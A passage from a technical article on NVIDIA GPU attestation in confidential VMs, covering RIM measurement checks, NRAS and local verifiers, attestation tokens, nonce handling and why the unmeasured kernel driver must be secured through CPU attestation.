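If both files had an active value for record 5 and the verifier used the VBIOS value, the driver firmware that record 5 was supposed to cover would go unchecked. If it allowed either value, a hash meant for one component would be accepted for the other. Both choices would weaken the check without any visible sign, so the verifier rejects the pair. NVIDIA treats such a conflict as a fault in the files and advises the user to try another driver or VBIOS version and report the problem. A separate error covers a single RIM that assigns several measurements to the same record.

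### A worked example

Suppose a GPU has passed every check before the comparison, and its report contains five records instead of 64. The hashes in the table are fictitious and have four digits, whereas real ones have 96.

| Record | Driver RIM | VBIOS RIM | Report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | inactive | 09fd | 09fd | Match |
| 1 | a41c | inactive | a41c | Match |
| 2 | inactive | c3a8 | d615 | Mismatch |
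| 3 | 77e0 or 5b92 | inactive | 5b92 | Match with the second alternative |
| 4 | inactive | inactive | 30bb | Not compared |

Here D = {1, 3} and V = {0, 2}. The sets do not overlap, so the verifier can merge them. Record 2 has the wrong value, and one wrong record is enough to fail the GPU.

The verifier reports its findings as claims, which are named statements with a value. These are the main ones for this GPU, under the names in version 3.0 of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*:

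| Claim | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain-fwid-match` | true | The firmware identities agree |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` | true | The report answers this request |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified` | true | The attestation key signed the report |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-rim-signature-verified` | true | NVIDIA signed the driver RIM |
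| `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-rim-signature-verified` | true | NVIDIA signed the VBIOS RIM |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-index-no-conflict` | true | No record is active in both RIMs |
| `measres` | fail | At least one measurement is wrong |
| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | false | The GPU failed |

The last claim is part of a short overall statement that also contains the nonce and a hash of the detailed claims. If anyone replaced the detailed claims, the hash would no longer match.

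If the VBIOS RIM had also contained an active value for record 3, `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-index-no-conflict` would be false. NRAS has an error code for this conflict, and when it returns an error, it includes an empty claim.

Version 2.0 used a single true-or-false claim to cover the validity of the device's certificate chain, its expiry, its revocation status and the firmware identity. Version 3.0 gives more detail, so a relying party can tell an expired certificate from a revoked one. The definition of the architecture check still accepts only Ampere and Hopper, but NVIDIA also publishes RIMs for the later Blackwell generation, so the definition is probably out of date.

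### What a pass leaves to the relying party

A GPU with old firmware can pass this algorithm. If the host flashes a VBIOS that NVIDIA signed years ago and that has a known flaw, the report contains the old version number, the verifier fetches the RIM for that version, and every hash matches. The overall result is then true unless NVIDIA has revoked the old release. The claims also include the driver and VBIOS versions as text, so a relying party can set a minimum for each.

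NVIDIA's *Relying Party Policy* describes a function that checks the claims against a policy written in Rego, a language for access rules. NVIDIA's sample policy treats the claims as not matching by default, which is safer because a missing or misspelt claim then leads to a refusal.

However, the policy can also refuse a healthy GPU. In the forum thread *CPU attestation failure in AMD SEV SNP CVM + H100*, the verifier reported that all measurements matched, but the token then failed the user's policy on a claim called `x-nv-gpu-vbios-index-conflict`. NVIDIA's current lists don't include that claim, but they do include `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-index-no-conflict`, for which "true" is the good value. The policy and the verifier most likely came from different software versions. The reply in the thread suggested running a different test script.

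A pass also doesn't cover the kernel driver, which the GPU does not measure. The developer who asked about driver measurements had compiled and loaded a modified kernel module, and was surprised that RIM verification still passed. A malicious driver could leak the session keys while the GPU passes every check. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* therefore recommends enabling Secure Boot in the guest, so that only drivers signed by the Linux distribution can load.

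### A false alarm from repaired memory

When NVIDIA's diagnostics switch off a faulty channel in a Hopper GPU's HBM3 (high-bandwidth memory), the fuse measurements change, and older RIMs do not contain the new value.

NVIDIA's advisory names five affected driver versions: 550.54.14, 550.54.15, 550.90.07, 550.90.12 and 550.113. Its title omits the last one, giving a range that ends at 550.90.12. A repaired GPU with one of these drivers may fail with a measurement mismatch, the same error that tampered firmware could cause. Driver 550.127.05 and later versions accept repaired GPUs. NVIDIA does not explain how the fix works, but the RIM format suggests a simple method, adding the repaired GPU's value as an alternative.

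The H100 in clauverjat's log passed with driver 550.90.07, which is on the list, so the driver alone does not cause the failure. It also depends on the GPU's repair history, which a customer renting the GPU does not know. NVIDIA suggests showing the advisory to the security team to confirm that the failure has a known cause, but the advisory cannot establish the cause for a particular GPU. Upgrading the driver and attesting again is a better test, because a GPU whose only problem is a repaired memory channel should then pass.

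### A false alarm at record 9

Google warns in its documentation that GPU attestation on its confidential VMs might fail with a mismatch at record 9. Fully stopping the VM and starting it again clears the error, but rebooting from inside the guest does not. Google says it is working with NVIDIA on a fix.

*Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, a GitHub bug report by lripoll96 (2026), gives an example of this. The user ran an H100 in an Intel TDX VM on Google Cloud with driver 580.126.09. The VM was a Spot instance, a cheaper kind that Google can stop at any time. The GPU failed verification on 19 February 2026 after a reboot, passed on 1 March after a fresh start, and failed again on 2 March after an automatic reboot.

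In both failures, the certificate chains were valid, the nonce and firmware identity matched, and the signatures on the report and both RIMs were good. Record 9 was the only mismatch, but the overall result was still false. The expected hash began with 4b3e and the measured one with c80a, and neither value changed between the two failures. Random corruption would not produce the same wrong hash twice. The host could not have altered the report on its way to the verifier, because that would have broken the signature. A genuine GPU must therefore have recorded a value different from the expected one.

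The pattern suggests that some GPU setting survives a guest reboot and returns to normal only when Google releases the hardware, but this is a guess, as Google does not give a cause. The user asked what record 9 measures, because NVIDIA's RIM files give the records only generic names such as `Measurement_1`. The user could not test the guess by resetting the GPU, since Google Cloud does not allow this from inside the VM.

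### What to do about a mismatch

A mismatch can occur without an attack. In both of these cases, a genuine GPU accurately reported a state that the RIMs did not list. The H100's developer mode or an unsupported driver or VBIOS version can also cause a mismatch. The general edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists the possible causes as incorrect settings, an altered device, altered software or harmful activity. The verifier cannot determine which of these applies from the hashes, which show only whether the measured state matches the expected one.

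The guest should still treat the GPU as failed until someone has found the cause. NVIDIA advises resetting the device, reloading the driver and verifying again. If the mismatch remains, the user should stop using the device and tell the machine's owner. In a cloud, the owner is the company that runs the host, which is untrusted under the threat model, so its explanation cannot replace a passing check.

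Restarting the VM may not explain why its GPU failed verification. After a full stop, the cloud company may place the VM on a different server with a different GPU, and a pass then shows only that the new GPU is in the expected state.

Telling the verifier to ignore record 9 would be worse. The verifier would then accept any value for that record, including one that results from a real attack, and customers do not know what the record protects. Accepting only the hash beginning with c80a would be a smaller concession, but it would still approve a GPU state that nobody has explained.

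### Setting the ready state

The algorithm ends with a verdict, but the GPU does not act on it. According to NVIDIA, the GPU does not become ready automatically after attestation. The user, or the control software that manages the guest, has to set the ready state with a separate command:

`sudo nvidia-smi conf-compute -srs 1`

The command needs administrator rights in the guest. Keeping it separate from verification lets a customer apply rules that the verifier does not include, such as a minimum VBIOS version or a successful check of the CPU quote.

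The command contains no token or other proof that verification took place, so an administrator can run it after a failed check, or without any check. A startup script should therefore read the verifier's result and stop if the GPU fails. A script that runs both commands regardless of the result will put a failed GPU into service.

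## Who does the checking in the local and the remote arrangement?

NVIDIA's attestation software can check the evidence itself, which NVIDIA calls local verification, or send it to NRAS for remote verification. By default, a local verifier still downloads RIMs and revocation answers from NVIDIA's servers, so only the comparison is local. The guest, the customer's own server or another company's service could run the local verifier.

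### nvTrust and NVAT

NVIDIA first published its guest software in nvTrust, a repository of Python tools. The repository contained a standalone local verifier, which users ran with the command `cc_admin`, and an Attestation SDK, a library that other programs call for local or remote verification. NVIDIA later merged the verifier into the SDK.

The successor is the NVIDIA Attestation SDK (NVAT), which is written in C++ and includes the command-line program `nvattest`. NVIDIA released version 1.0.0 in January 2026 and version 1.2.0 in March. According to NVIDIA's migration guide, the Python SDK received no new features after 15 March 2026, and all support, including security patches, ended on 15 September. A guest that still uses the Python verifier bases a security decision on code that NVIDIA no longer maintains. New users could easily start with the Python verifier, because NVIDIA's *Attestation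 using Local Verifier* still gives its example in Python.

After the checks, the Python SDK set the GPU's ready state automatically, whereas NVAT leaves this to the user. A startup script written for the Python SDK will therefore leave the GPU unusable under NVAT until someone adds the command to set that state, which is inconvenient but not a security hole. Users also have to rewrite their policies, because the Python SDK took rules in JSON and NVAT takes Rego.

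### Verification inside the guest

An administrator starts the check with `nvattest attest --device gpu --verifier local`. The last option is unnecessary, because `nvattest` verifies locally unless told otherwise. The data then flow as follows:

1. `nvattest` collects the report and certificate chain of each GPU through NVML, using a nonce that the user supplied or that it generated itself.
2. It requests the matching driver and VBIOS RIMs from NVIDIA's RIM service.
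3. It sends OCSP requests about the certificates to NVIDIA's revocation service.
4. It checks the evidence in its own process, inside the guest.
5. It applies the customer's policy, if there is one, and returns the claims and a result code to whoever called it.

In the local arrangement, the attestation report never leaves the guest, but the guest does send RIM and OCSP requests. The RIM requests contain the driver and VBIOS versions, and the OCSP requests identify each certificate by its serial number. The device identity certificate belongs to one GPU, so NVIDIA can recognise the GPU from a request about that certificate. The guest receives signed RIM files and signed revocation answers in return.

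An operator can point `nvattest` at a different RIM or OCSP address, such as a mirror inside a company network. Like the host, the mirror could withhold RIMs but could not alter them unnoticed.

NVIDIA's documents differ on what a successful result code means when the customer adds a policy. *Attestation*, the reference page for NVAT's main function, defines success as a true overall attestation result when there is no policy, and as claims that satisfy the policy when there is one. The migration guide instead describes success as passing both attestation and the policy.

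The difference matters because NVIDIA's sample policy checks only the device type, secure boot and whether debugging is disabled. If the reference page is right, a GPU with a wrong measurement could satisfy that policy and produce a success code. A policy should therefore also require `measres`, the claim about the measurements, to equal "success". This adds one line and is correct whichever description is accurate.

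### Verification by NRAS

With `--verifier remote`, the program in the guest collects the evidence and NRAS checks it. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* calls this program the "Local GPU Verifier" even in this arrangement.

The guest sends NRAS one request containing the nonce, the GPU architecture, and a list of each GPU's evidence and certificate chain. Since version 3 of the interface, the evidence has consisted of the SPDM request and the GPU's response.

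In the remote arrangement, NRAS does the checks that the verifier in the guest would have done, including the calls to NVIDIA's RIM and OCSP services, according to a joint Intel and NVIDIA post by Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues. The guest therefore contacts only NRAS for a verdict, and NRAS returns a signed attestation token.

A request to NRAS gives NVIDIA more information than a local check does. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to NRAS states that the company collects IP addresses, the GPU's unique identity and its device certificates. It says NVIDIA deletes them when it no longer needs them for the service, security or troubleshooting, but sets no fixed period. The same page states that NRAS runs in a "secure, attested enclave", a protected environment comparable to a CVM, but does not explain how a customer could check this.

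NVIDIA has revised the interface several times, and old client software may still expect an old format. NVIDIA's *Releases* and its interface reference give this history:

| NRAS interface | Introduced | What it returns | Claims version |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | July 2023 | One token for one GPU | 1.0 |
| v2 | August 2024, early access | A bundle covering several devices | 1.0 |
| v3 | October 2024 | A bundle covering several devices | 2.0 |
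| v4 | April 2025 | A bundle covering several devices | 2.0 or 3.0 |

### What the token contains

The token is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a common format for signed statements on the web. A JWT has a header that names the signing method, a payload that holds the claims, and a signature over both. The payload is encoded but not encrypted, so anyone who obtains a token can read the claims, including the GPU's identity.

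For its claims, NVIDIA follows RFC 9711, the standard for Entity Attestation Tokens (EATs). The current form is a "detached EAT bundle", which keeps the overall verdict apart from the details of each device:

```
[
  ["JWT", "overall token"],
  {
    "GPU-0": "token for the first GPU",
    "GPU-1": "token for the second GPU"
  }
]
```

The overall token contains the verdict, the nonce, the issuer and the version of the claims. Its `submods` entry holds a SHA-256 hash of each device's claims, so nobody can replace a failed GPU's token with a healthy GPU's token undetected.

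The overall token gives a relying party a yes or no result. To require a minimum VBIOS version, the relying party also needs the device tokens.

### How a relying party checks the token

Reading the verdict without checking the signature would be a mistake, because anyone can write a payload that contains the word "true". A relying party should go through these steps:

1. Fetch NVIDIA's public keys, which NVIDIA publishes on the NRAS server as a JSON Web Key Set, a standard file that lists public keys.
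2. Select the key that the token's header identifies, and verify the signature on the overall token. Refuse a token that has no signature.
3. Check that the issuer is NRAS and that the nonce is the one the relying party chose.
4. Check that the token has not expired.
5. Hash each device's claims and compare the results with the hashes in the overall token.
6. Read the verdict and apply the relying party's own policy to the device claims.

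The security of step 1 depends on an authenticated HTTPS connection to NVIDIA's server. An attacker who could substitute the key set could sign tokens that pass every later step.

The relying party has to choose the nonce. If the guest chooses it, a remote customer can confirm that the token contains some nonce but not that the GPU signed the report recently.

NVIDIA's lists of claims do not specify how long an NRAS token lasts. A relying party should read the expiry time from the token itself and set its own maximum age, particularly before it releases a decryption key. The sample token in the Trust Authority documentation by Intel (2026) has a cautious lifetime of five minutes, with an issue time of 1781642537 and an expiry time of 1781642837, both in seconds. Expiry limits how long someone can reuse the token, but it does not mean that anyone has checked the GPU again in the meantime.

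### Several GPUs in one token

A guest with eight GPUs can submit all their evidence in one request. The overall result is true only if every GPU in the request passes. In one of Intel's samples, GPU-0 passes and GPU-1 fails because neither of its RIMs has the right version, so the overall result is false. The device claims let an operator find the faulty GPU and take it out of service while keeping the other.

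The overall result covers only the GPUs in the request. If a guest with eight GPUs submits evidence for seven, the result can still be true with the eighth unchecked. A relying party that knows how many GPUs the guest should have can count the entries. It should also check that the `ueid` values, which identify the devices, are all different, in case one GPU's evidence appears twice.

NRAS numbers its results in the order of the evidence list, so the label "GPU-0" refers to whichever GPU came first in that request. NVIDIA's release notes write the label as `gpu-0`, while NVIDIA's and Intel's sample outputs use `GPU-0`. A policy that loops over all the entries, as Intel's sample policies do, doesn't depend on the spelling.

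### Where the check runs, and who runs it

NVIDIA's *GPU Evidence Verification* defines the local verifier as one that examines evidence "in the current process". That process need not run on the machine that has the GPU. NVIDIA recommends running it either in a protected environment connected to the GPU, which here means the confidential VM, or in a remote attestation service in a secure cloud environment. NVIDIA warns that if the check runs anywhere else, someone with high privileges on the host could interfere with it.

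A customer can move the check out of the guest without giving it to NVIDIA by using two commands described in NVIDIA's *Command Reference*. In the guest, `nvattest collect-evidence --format json` produces the architecture, nonce, report and certificate chain of each GPU, which the guest saves to a file and sends to the customer. On the customer's server, `nvattest attest` reads the file, checks the evidence and contacts NVIDIA's RIM and OCSP services. The verifier type is still "local", although the GPU may be far from the server.

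The customer has to give the second command the nonce that belongs to the evidence. The customer should generate this nonce first, send it to the guest, and use their own record of it when checking. If they copied the nonce from the file instead, the check would not detect a replay, because a replayed file always matches its own nonce.

In self-hosted verification, the relying party or a third party runs the verifier outside the guest. Running an attestation service does not always amount to self-hosted verification, because many such services pass the GPU evidence on to NRAS.

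Intel Trust Authority, for example, uses what Intel calls composite attestation. Its client software in the guest collects the CPU quote and the GPU evidence and sends both to Intel. Intel checks the quote and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS. Intel then verifies the token NRAS returns, places its contents in a section called `nvgpu` and signs a new token that covers both processors.

The relying party then checks Intel's signature. In Intel's sample, the `nvgpu` section contains NVIDIA's claims but no NVIDIA signature, so the relying party depends on Intel to have checked the NRAS token and copied its claims correctly. All the GPU results in the sample are good, but the CPU section lists the Intel platform as "OutOfDate", with six security advisories. A policy that checked only the GPU results would accept the sample, so the relying party needs to check both sections.

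If NRAS is slow or unavailable, Intel issues no token. The nonce that Intel issued for the request can also expire during a long delay, so Intel recommends that client software retry. To reduce this dependence, Trust Authority can use a "local" NVIDIA verifier, which runs as part of its own service rather than in the guest. This removes the call to NRAS, but the verifier still needs RIMs and certificate status from NVIDIA. Intel says its error handling in this mode does not yet match that of NRAS.

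Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs packaged applications inside confidential VMs, uses a verifier called Trustee. In its *Attestation* page for this system, NVIDIA tells customers to set up Trustee in an environment they trust. When an application needs a secret, such as the key to an encrypted model, software in the guest collects evidence from the CPU and the GPU and sends it to Trustee. Trustee evaluates the evidence and releases the secret only if the result satisfies the customer's policy.

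By default, Trustee sends the GPU evidence to NRAS. NVIDIA then decides whether the GPU is genuine and in an approved state, while the customer decides who gets the secret. Because the request comes from Trustee, NRAS receives Trustee's IP address rather than the guest's, but the evidence still identifies the GPU.

In a direct NRAS arrangement, the guest can obtain a token and show it to a relying party, much as a traveller shows a passport. With Trustee, the guest instead hands over the raw evidence, and the party that holds the secret arranges the check. Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model, after an employer who contacts an agency about an applicant. Trust Authority supports both models, according to Yeluri and colleagues.

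| Arrangement | Where the GPU check runs | Who runs the check | NVIDIA services the verifier or broker contacts | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-guest `nvattest` | Confidential VM | Customer | RIM and OCSP | Claims and a result code |
| NRAS called by the guest | NVIDIA's cloud | NVIDIA | NRAS | Token signed by NVIDIA |
| `nvattest` on a saved evidence file | Customer's server | Customer | RIM and OCSP | Claims and a result code |
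| Trust Authority, forwarding to NRAS | NVIDIA's cloud | NVIDIA | NRAS | Token signed by Intel |
| Trust Authority with its local verifier | Trust Authority | Intel | RIM and OCSP | Token signed by Intel |
| Trustee in its default configuration | NVIDIA's cloud | NVIDIA | NRAS | The secret, or a refusal |

Trust Authority and Trustee package the result differently, which makes it hard to move a policy from one to the other. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (2026), an Internet-Draft from July, proposes a common result for an Intel TDX guest with a confidential GPU, with standard fields for the issuer, issue time and expiry. Its trust model assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over links such as NVLink, so the profile would not cover deployments where they do.

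### What the local verifier and NRAS each put in a token

For some time, the two verifiers reported the same checks differently. NVIDIA lists 29 claims for the local verifier and 35 for NRAS under version 1.0, and only six names appear in both lists. A policy written for one verifier would mostly refer to claims the other did not produce.

| What the claim covers | Local verifier, 1.0 | NRAS, 1.0 | Both, 3.0 |
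|---|---|---|---|
| The nonce matches | `x-nv-gpu-nonce-match` | `x-nvidia-gpu-nonce-match` | `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` |
| The measurements match | `x-nv-gpu-measurements-match` | `x-nvidia-gpu-measurements-match` and `measres` | `measres` |
| Driver version | None | `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version` | `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version` |
| The OCSP answer contains the right nonce | `x-nv-gpu-cert-ocsp-nonce-match` | None | `x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-nonce-matches` |
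| Which records did not match | None | `x-nvidia-mismatch-indexes` | None |

The tokens differed in content as well as names. Version 1.0 of the local token recorded the steps of the procedure in detail, including whether the verifier had found a GPU and a root certificate, but it did not contain the driver or VBIOS version as text. A relying party could therefore refuse an old VBIOS based on an NRAS token but not a local one.

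Version 2.0 gave the Python SDK and NRAS one shared list of claims, and version 3.0 extended it to NVAT. NVAT supports only version 3.0, so a customer who moves from the Python SDK may need new claim names in the policy as well as a new policy language. Version 3.0 also no longer lists the records that failed to match, so someone investigating a fault like the one at record 9 has to find the record number in the verifier's log.

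Small inconsistencies remain in the claims. NVIDIA's sample policy for NVAT requires a claim called `x-nvidia-device-type`, which appears in `nvattest` output but not in the published list for version 3.0 or in Intel's sample tokens. The published values for `measres` are "success" and "fail", but Intel's sample of a failed GPU has "comparison-fail", the wording from version 1.0. That GPU would pass a policy that rejects only "fail" but not one that requires "success".

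### Who signs a local token

The lasting difference between the two arrangements is who signs the token. NRAS signs with a key that NVIDIA holds, and any relying party can fetch the matching public key. A local verifier has no such key, so the program that calls it must supply one. NVIDIA's *nvat_get_detached_eat_es384* documents the NVAT function that produces the token and takes this private key, which must be for ECDSA, a common signature scheme, on the P-384 curve. If the program supplies no key, NVAT produces an unsigned token.

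The `nvattest` command has no documented option for a signing key. Its reference page describes the output as a "signed" bundle. That is accurate for a token from NRAS, but a local check run from the command line probably produces an unsigned one. A customer who wants a signed local token has to write a program that uses NVAT directly.

NVAT sets a token's issuer name to "NVAT-LOCAL-VERIFIER" by default, but the calling program can supply any text instead, including the issuer name that NRAS uses. The relying party must therefore check which key signed the token and ignore any issuer name that the signature does not support.

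NVIDIA's *Introduction* to NVAT lists "secure JWT signing in local verifiers" among its improvements over nvTrust, which implies that NVIDIA considered the earlier method inadequate. Even if the signature scheme is sound, signing with the guest's own key proves only that someone with access to that key produced the token.

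## When can an outsider trust a check made inside the guest?

A check made inside the guest is good enough for the guest to decide whether to put its own data on the GPU. An outsider may also use the result to decide whether to send anything, for example when a hospital wants to send patient records to a model running in another company's confidential VM. The outsider has less reason to trust the check, because someone else set up the machine that holds both the checking program and the key that signs its result.

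### When the guest checks for its own sake

A guest that checks its own GPU relies on almost no additional software. The verifier runs in the same encrypted memory as the data, so an attacker who could alter the verifier could also read the data, and would not need a fake GPU.

This reasoning assumes that the guest's software was sound when it started. In *PAL*M*'s adversary model, the host creates the confidential VM, so the VM is untrusted until someone checks its CPU quote. The host could start a VM from an altered disk image, and the CPU would protect the altered software just as it would protect the original. An altered verifier could then report a pass for any GPU.

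A confidential VM usually starts without secrets. An outsider checks the CPU quote and then sends the data, or the key that decrypts it. If the quote identifies an image whose startup code refuses any GPU that fails verification, the outsider doesn't need to see the GPU's evidence. The data can wait in the CPU's encrypted memory until the startup code has checked the GPU. This is the best case for in-guest verification, and it depends on how much of the guest's software the quote covers.

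### What an outsider has to assume

An outsider who accepts a verdict from inside the guest makes four assumptions:

- The verifier's code is the code that the outsider expects.
- The kernel driver beneath the verifier is honest.
- The collateral (root certificates, RIMs and revocation answers) is genuine and fresh.
- The verdict reaches the outsider unaltered.

The collateral is the easiest to secure because NVIDIA signs the RIMs and revocation responses, and the root certificates come with the verifier. A revocation response may still be out of date. The other three assumptions depend mainly on the CPU quote.

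### Is the verifier the expected program?

Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, describe four levels of attestation for a confidential VM:

1. the processor and its security hardware;
2. the firmware, including the firmware that starts the guest;
3. the guest's operating system kernel;
4. everything above the kernel, such as system services and applications.

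Basic attestation mainly covers the first two levels, and only as they were at launch. A verifier such as `nvattest` is in the fourth level, so a basic CPU quote contains no information about it. According to the team, cloud companies do not always provide evidence for the whole stack.

How far an outsider can trust the check depends heavily on the CPU, as Google Cloud's documentation shows. With AMD SEV-SNP, the report signed by the hardware covers the hardware and firmware. Evidence about the boot loader and the kernel comes from a vTPM, a software version of a security chip, which Google manages. An outsider who accepts that evidence is trusting Google, which also runs the host.

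With Intel TDX, the CPU records the guest's firmware in a register called MRTD and the rest of the boot chain in four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. Software in the guest can extend RTMR3. A startup script can therefore hash the verifier and add the hash to RTMR3 before running the verifier, provided the measured image contains the script.

The outsider also has to know which values are correct. CENSUS, an Athens security company, studied TDX guests with H100 GPUs on Google Cloud in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). The team put the kernel, initial file system and boot options of Ubuntu 24.04 into one file, calculated the expected measurements and compared them with the quote. RTMR1 matched. The team did not calculate RTMR0 in advance because its contents vary more.

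The components from Google and Intel were harder to check. Google provided a tool for reproducing the measurement of its VM firmware but did not provide the firmware's source code. For the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates confidential VMs from the host, the team found no official way to rebuild the code and confirm its hash. An outsider could therefore verify an image they had built themselves, but had to accept Google's and Intel's values for the software beneath it.

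### The driver that GPU attestation does not measure

Even a genuine verifier receives its evidence through the NVIDIA kernel driver, which GPU attestation does not cover. The developer whose modified kernel module passed RIM verification asked for the reason in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

The developer had altered the module for a separate investigation, not to test attestation. They had assumed the driver RIM contained hashes of the kernel modules, or values derived from them, in which case the check should have failed.

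According to the reply, the "driver" measurements are hashes of the GPU firmware that the kernel driver loads, usually from the guest's `/lib/firmware/nvidia/` directory. The developer had changed the module but presumably not the firmware, so every hash was still correct. The reply said that "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly."

This was one person's test, but the result follows from the design. The GPU can hash the firmware it receives, but it cannot inspect the guest's kernel. CENSUS gives the same explanation in its study. A claim such as `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version` therefore names a release but does not prove that the kernel is running NVIDIA's code for it.

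The host could exploit the gap if the guest's disk has no protection and the CPU quote covers nothing beyond the kernel:

1. The host replaces the NVIDIA driver file on the disk before the guest starts.
2. The guest boots the expected kernel, so the quote is correct, and then loads the altered driver.
3. The altered driver opens a normal SPDM session with a genuine H100 and derives the session keys.
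4. The H100 returns a valid report with the right nonce, and the verifier passes it.
5. The driver copies the master secret into shared memory, where the host reads it and decrypts the traffic that it has recorded from the bus.

The driver runs in the guest's kernel, so it could also copy the customer's data directly. Gu and colleagues count the whole confidential VM as part of what a user has to trust. The VM holds all the sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU, and it has full power to configure the GPU.

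### Securing the driver from the CPU side

The developer concluded that the driver's integrity has to come from CPU attestation, and suggested two Linux features, dm-verity and IMA. Google recommends Secure Boot. The three work differently:

| Mechanism | How it protects the driver | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Boot | The guest loads only kernel code with an accepted signature | An old signed driver with a known flaw still loads |
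| dm-verity | The kernel checks each block of a read-only disk against a tree of hashes | The top hash must itself be in something the CPU measures, such as the boot options |
| IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture) | The kernel hashes files before using them and adds the hashes to a log | The outsider needs a list of acceptable hashes to compare with the log |

Secure Boot is the simplest to use, because a Google Cloud customer just turns it on when creating the VM. It would have rejected the developer's module, unless the developer had also added their own signing key. Google calls the official driver the "root of trust" for attesting the GPU. The GPU's evidence is rooted in a key inside the chip, but the guest depends on the driver to connect that evidence to the session that carries the guest's data.

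An outsider also needs proof that Secure Boot was on. The person who created the VM can see the setting, but a customer elsewhere has to find it in the signed boot measurements. Secure Boot does not check ordinary programs, so it protects the driver but not `nvattest`.

A read-only disk with dm-verity covers both, because it can hold the driver, the verifier and the startup script. Edgeless Systems describes a similar arrangement for Continuum, its system for running AI models on encrypted requests. The guest boots from a read-only, integrity-protected file system, and any change to the image changes the boot measurements. Only machines that pass attestation receive the secrets needed to decrypt requests. The operator has to publish new expected values with each driver update, which is a burden but prevents anyone from changing the driver unnoticed.

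Installing the driver after boot weakens this protection. In the CENSUS test, a script installed the NVIDIA drivers and libraries when the VM first started. An image measured before then cannot contain them, and CENSUS does not report measuring the driver afterwards. An outsider can more easily verify a driver that the image's builder installs in advance.

### Getting the verdict out of the guest

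A locally signed token is useful to an outsider only if something ties its signing key to the software in the guest. The CPU quote can do this, because both TDX and SEV-SNP let the guest put 64 bytes of its choice into the quote, enough for a 32-byte nonce and a 32-byte hash of the public key. The outsider can then confirm that software with the measurements listed in the quote presented that key.

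CENSUS used this method to protect a connection. Intel's combined CPU and GPU attestation did not work on Google Cloud at the time because of compatibility problems, so the team linked the two checks itself:

1. The client, which is the outsider's program, sends a random nonce to a server program in the guest.
2. The server creates a key pair and a self-signed certificate. It obtains a CPU quote containing the nonce and a hash of the certificate, and sends the quote and the certificate to the client.
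3. The client checks the quote's signature against Intel's root certificate, compares the measurements with known values, and confirms the nonce and the certificate hash.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection and checks that the server uses the same certificate.
5. The server generates a new nonce, attests the GPU through NRAS and returns the token.
6. The client validates the token, applies its policy and uploads its workload over the same connection.

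The hash in step 2 prevents the host from posing as the guest. If the host put its own certificate in the message, the hash would no longer match the quote. If the host passed on the genuine certificate, it could not complete the connection without the private key.

### Who picks the nonce?

In step 5 of the CENSUS design, the server in the guest picks the nonce for the GPU, so the client cannot tell from the nonce how recent the GPU's evidence is.

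If the quote covers the server program, this does little harm, because the client knows that the program generates a new nonce each time. It matters if something in the guest has escaped measurement. Malicious software could choose an old nonce and return an old token that is still within its lifetime, even if the GPU has since changed state or gone. A safer design would calculate the GPU's nonce from the client's:

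GPU nonce = SHA-256(client nonce ‖ certificate hash)

The result is 32 bytes long, the length the GPU expects. The client can calculate the same value and compare it with the one in the token, so the design needs no extra message.

In Intel Trust Authority's GPU-only attestation, the client software in the guest generates the nonce, but Intel's sample Go code for collecting GPU evidence takes one from the verifier. A nonce from the verifier is sound if the outsider trusts that verifier and checks when it issued the token. Intel recommends attesting the CPU and GPU together, because a GPU alone is not a complete protected environment and depends on the confidential VM for its data and commands.

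A fresh nonce shows that a genuine GPU answered recently, but not which machine contains it. A guest with a malicious driver could send the outsider's nonce to a healthy H100 in another building and return that GPU's report. An honest driver prevents this by requesting the report from the GPU with which it has a session.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a closer link between the two checks, for a network of machines whose owners the customers do not trust. Software in the guest first obtains NVIDIA's attestation report for all the GPUs. It combines the report with details of the machine and embeds the result in the user data field of the TDX quote. The field holds only 64 bytes, so it most likely contains a hash. A key broker outside the guest then checks the TDX measurements and the NVIDIA report. If attestation fails, the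 VM does not finish starting and its disk stays encrypted.

This design stops anyone from pairing one guest's quote with a GPU report from elsewhere after the quote is issued. It can't detect a malicious driver that obtained the report from elsewhere before the guest requested the quote. The measured boot chain and the encrypted disk have to prevent that by making it hard for the host to plant such a driver.

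### What NRAS changes

When NRAS checks the evidence, the outsider no longer has to trust the verifier's code in the guest. Altered software in the guest could withhold the evidence or send something false, but it could not make NVIDIA sign a pass for a bad report. NVIDIA's signature also protects the verdict on its way to the outsider, who no longer has to rely on a signing key tied to the CPU quote to protect it.

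Using NRAS does not remove the need to trust the driver. A program in the guest still has to collect the evidence, and the driver still opens the session and holds its keys. In the five-step attack above, the H100 is genuine and its report is valid, so NRAS would return a valid token while the host read the customer's data. An outsider who checks an NRAS token but no CPU quote has verified the GPU but not the machine using it.

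The outsider now also depends on NRAS working correctly. This may seem to add no risk, because everyone who uses an H100 already trusts NVIDIA as its maker. A dishonest NVIDIA could certify a fake GPU or approve bad firmware, and a local verifier would accept either.

However, trusting NVIDIA as the manufacturer is different from trusting an online service that it runs. An intruder or a software fault in NRAS could produce a false pass without affecting the keys that certify GPUs. The false pass would also be hard to detect, because the token may go to only one customer, whereas a false RIM is a file that other customers can download and compare.

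CENSUS points out that a client that accepts a token from Intel's Trust Authority without comparing it with the original quote trusts the service rather than the hardware. The team found a non-malicious bug in the service during its tests and reported it to Intel. The same caution applies to NRAS. An outsider who receives the raw GPU evidence along with the token can check one against the other, at least on a sample of requests.

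### Letting the outsider check the evidence

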